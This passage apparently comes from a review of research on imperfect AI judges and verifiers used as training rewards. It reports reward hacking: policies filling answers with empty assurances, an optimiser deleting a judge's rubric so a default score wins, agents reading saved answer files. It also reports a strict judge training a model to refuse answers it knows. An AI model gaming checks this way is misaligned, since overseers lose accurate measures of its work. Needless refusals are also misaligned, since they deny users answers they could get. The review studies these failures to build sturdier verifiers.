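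These verifiers were small, mostly with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, because they had to run throughout training. Larger models resisted the probes better, though not reliably.

### A late collapse and its repair

Training on a model's own verdicts can work very well at first. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K by asking the model itself one question about each of its answers: "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability p of a yes:

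reward = log p

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as fast as with a reward based on the correct answers. Zhou's policy had learned nothing from self-judging on the same problems. Here, the policy could reason step by step, and it started as a base model without instruction tuning, so it had a lot of room for easy gains.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy repeated its final answer many times or filled its responses with empty assurances, such as a claim that the only logical conclusion was that its answer was correct.

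The collapse shows that high accuracy is not a lasting safeguard. The gap can't exceed 0.10 while the policy is 90% accurate, but once it starts to exploit the judge, its accuracy falls and the limit rises. Zhou's maths experiments didn't show this because accuracy hardly moved.

Adding three more models to the panel and averaging their rewards made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Updating the judge along with the policy didn't prevent it either, since the run that collapsed already did this. J-Zero also updates its judge and adds labelled pairs, but those labels carry little information about truth.

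A few known answers helped far more. When the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The 1% result is surprising because an empty assurance would still earn a high reward on the other 99% of questions. The logarithm in the reward may be part of the reason. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to the reward, but a judge given the correct answer might assign a wrong one a probability of 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.2. If that happens on one question in a hundred, it lowers the average reward by about 0.09, roughly as much as empty assurances add on the other questions. The researchers don't test this explanation, but they suggest that the known answers keep the judge's idea of correctness accurate.

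RecurSE's stopping index also uses a small number of checked answers, but only to decide when to stop training. Here the checked answers are part of the reward, so training can continue.

The same method gave some evidence on groundedness. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on 1,600 reading questions with an exact-match reward, then added a reward from the judge for answers that the passage supports, whether or not they seem true. On 300 questions from FaithEval, where the passages contradict common knowledge, accuracy rose from 61.8% with exact match alone to 70.4% with both rewards. But average accuracy on questions like the training ones fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because accuracy on a dataset that requires calculation fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Training on the judge's verdicts made the model follow the passage more closely but apparently made it worse at working out what the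 passage implies.

### Where self-judging held up

A judge without references can also stay reliable if answers are easy to check. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2, which may take a long search to find but only a moment to check.

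Qwen2.5-7B judged its own solutions during training under four different prompts. With the three looser prompts, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the most explicit prompt, training raised performance by around 20%, about as much as training with a program that checked the arithmetic. The judge saw only the final expression, so the policy's explanations couldn't affect the verdict.

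On integration problems, the judge's false-positive rate rose gradually from around 10%, but the policy kept improving. An imperfect judge can still be useful, but a developer has to keep measuring its errors to know whether they are still tolerable. In the Countdown case, though, a program could have checked the answers, so the judge replaced a rule that was already available.

### An optimiser that deleted the rubric

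Exploiting a judge doesn't require changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using one model, the optimiser, to rewrite another model's prompt and keep whichever version scored best. Most of the work was on legal and commercial documents, but one project rated the quality of code from 1 to 5.

In that project, the optimiser was supposed to bring a judge's ratings closer to reference ratings, but it replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a default rating of 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the placeholder as the best prompt, and only a human check caught the mistake.

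Rating everything 3 can produce a lower average error than a judge does. If the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by an average of 1.33. A 3 for each would be off by an average of only 0.67, but it wouldn't show which code is better.

Other failures were harder to spot. One optimiser added legal terms that the judge rewarded to every explanation, which raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system better at finding problems. In another project, agents scored 100% after finding saved copies of the expected answers, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to those files.

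PROCTOR, the system Wahi now uses, keeps the model judge, but fixed checks take precedence over its verdicts. For example, a program checks that a new prompt still produces output in the right format, and the judge's approval cannot override a failure. Some test sets also include a question that no honest agent could get right, so a perfect score shows that something has gone wrong.

Fixed checks can still enforce a mistake in the data. A software bug had marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, so the optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses. Rewriting the judge's rubric didn't help much. After four rounds of changes, exact agreement with the reference ratings had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the rating then raised it to 51.9%, but with 54 items that is only five more matches than in the previous round and three more than at the start.

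### Judges that reject too much

Wrong rejections get less attention than wrong acceptances, but the damage they do can be harder to see. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a November 2026 paper based on 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

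With the usual pass mark, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B was so lenient that the models never learned to hold back. Yue and Vance raised the pass mark until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. The strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers.

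After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former capitals that it had previously got right, but it still answered questions about present-day capitals. It still knew most of the answers it withheld, because when the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions. To confirm the cause, they took a less strict set of verdicts and changed only those on the 12 training answers by hand. The refusal rate was 5% when all 12 counted as right and 90% when all 12 counted as wrong.

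Models trained on the judges' verdicts refused about as many questions they could have answered as models trained on randomly placed rejections, but their refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal this. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were unsure about the same answers.

When a lenient judge rewarded a false answer, by contrast, the policy memorised it for that question, and very little of the effect carried over to new questions. Learning a false fact about one town doesn't teach a model anything false about another. In maths, however, a policy can use the same convincing style of working on any problem, which may be why the judge's errors spread so easily on GSM8K.

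The models did about as well when trained without a judge. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its samples had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" when they had disagreed. On new questions, these models scored within 0.2 points of models trained with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. One reason the gap was so small is that even training with the correct answers fixed only about one extra answer in a hundred. Training without a judge also kept about nine in ten of the former capitals.

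### Which errors do the most damage

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and concludes that the rate of errors matters less than whether a policy can find and repeat them. In one experiment it cites, reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lowered a model's accuracy only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word, which the policy could produce every time, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The evidence is narrow, however, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

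A judge's ranking of answers may therefore be more informative than its average score. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A model had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. A program could calculate the true reward for every answer because it could identify exactly which facts mattered to the decision.

One faulty verifier checked only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to list nearly everything. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When trained on the true reward instead, the policy reached 0.871.

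Training on verdicts from a judge based on Claude Haiku did no measurable harm, and the policy reached 0.865. In a test on pairs of explanations, this judge preferred the worse one about 9% of the time, compared with about 21% for the faulty verifier in a similar test. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a judge's rankings this way before training, but they tested this judge afterward, so the test explains the result rather than predicting it. The judge's task was also easy, because it only had to identify which facts an explanation mentioned, and the result comes from a single run.
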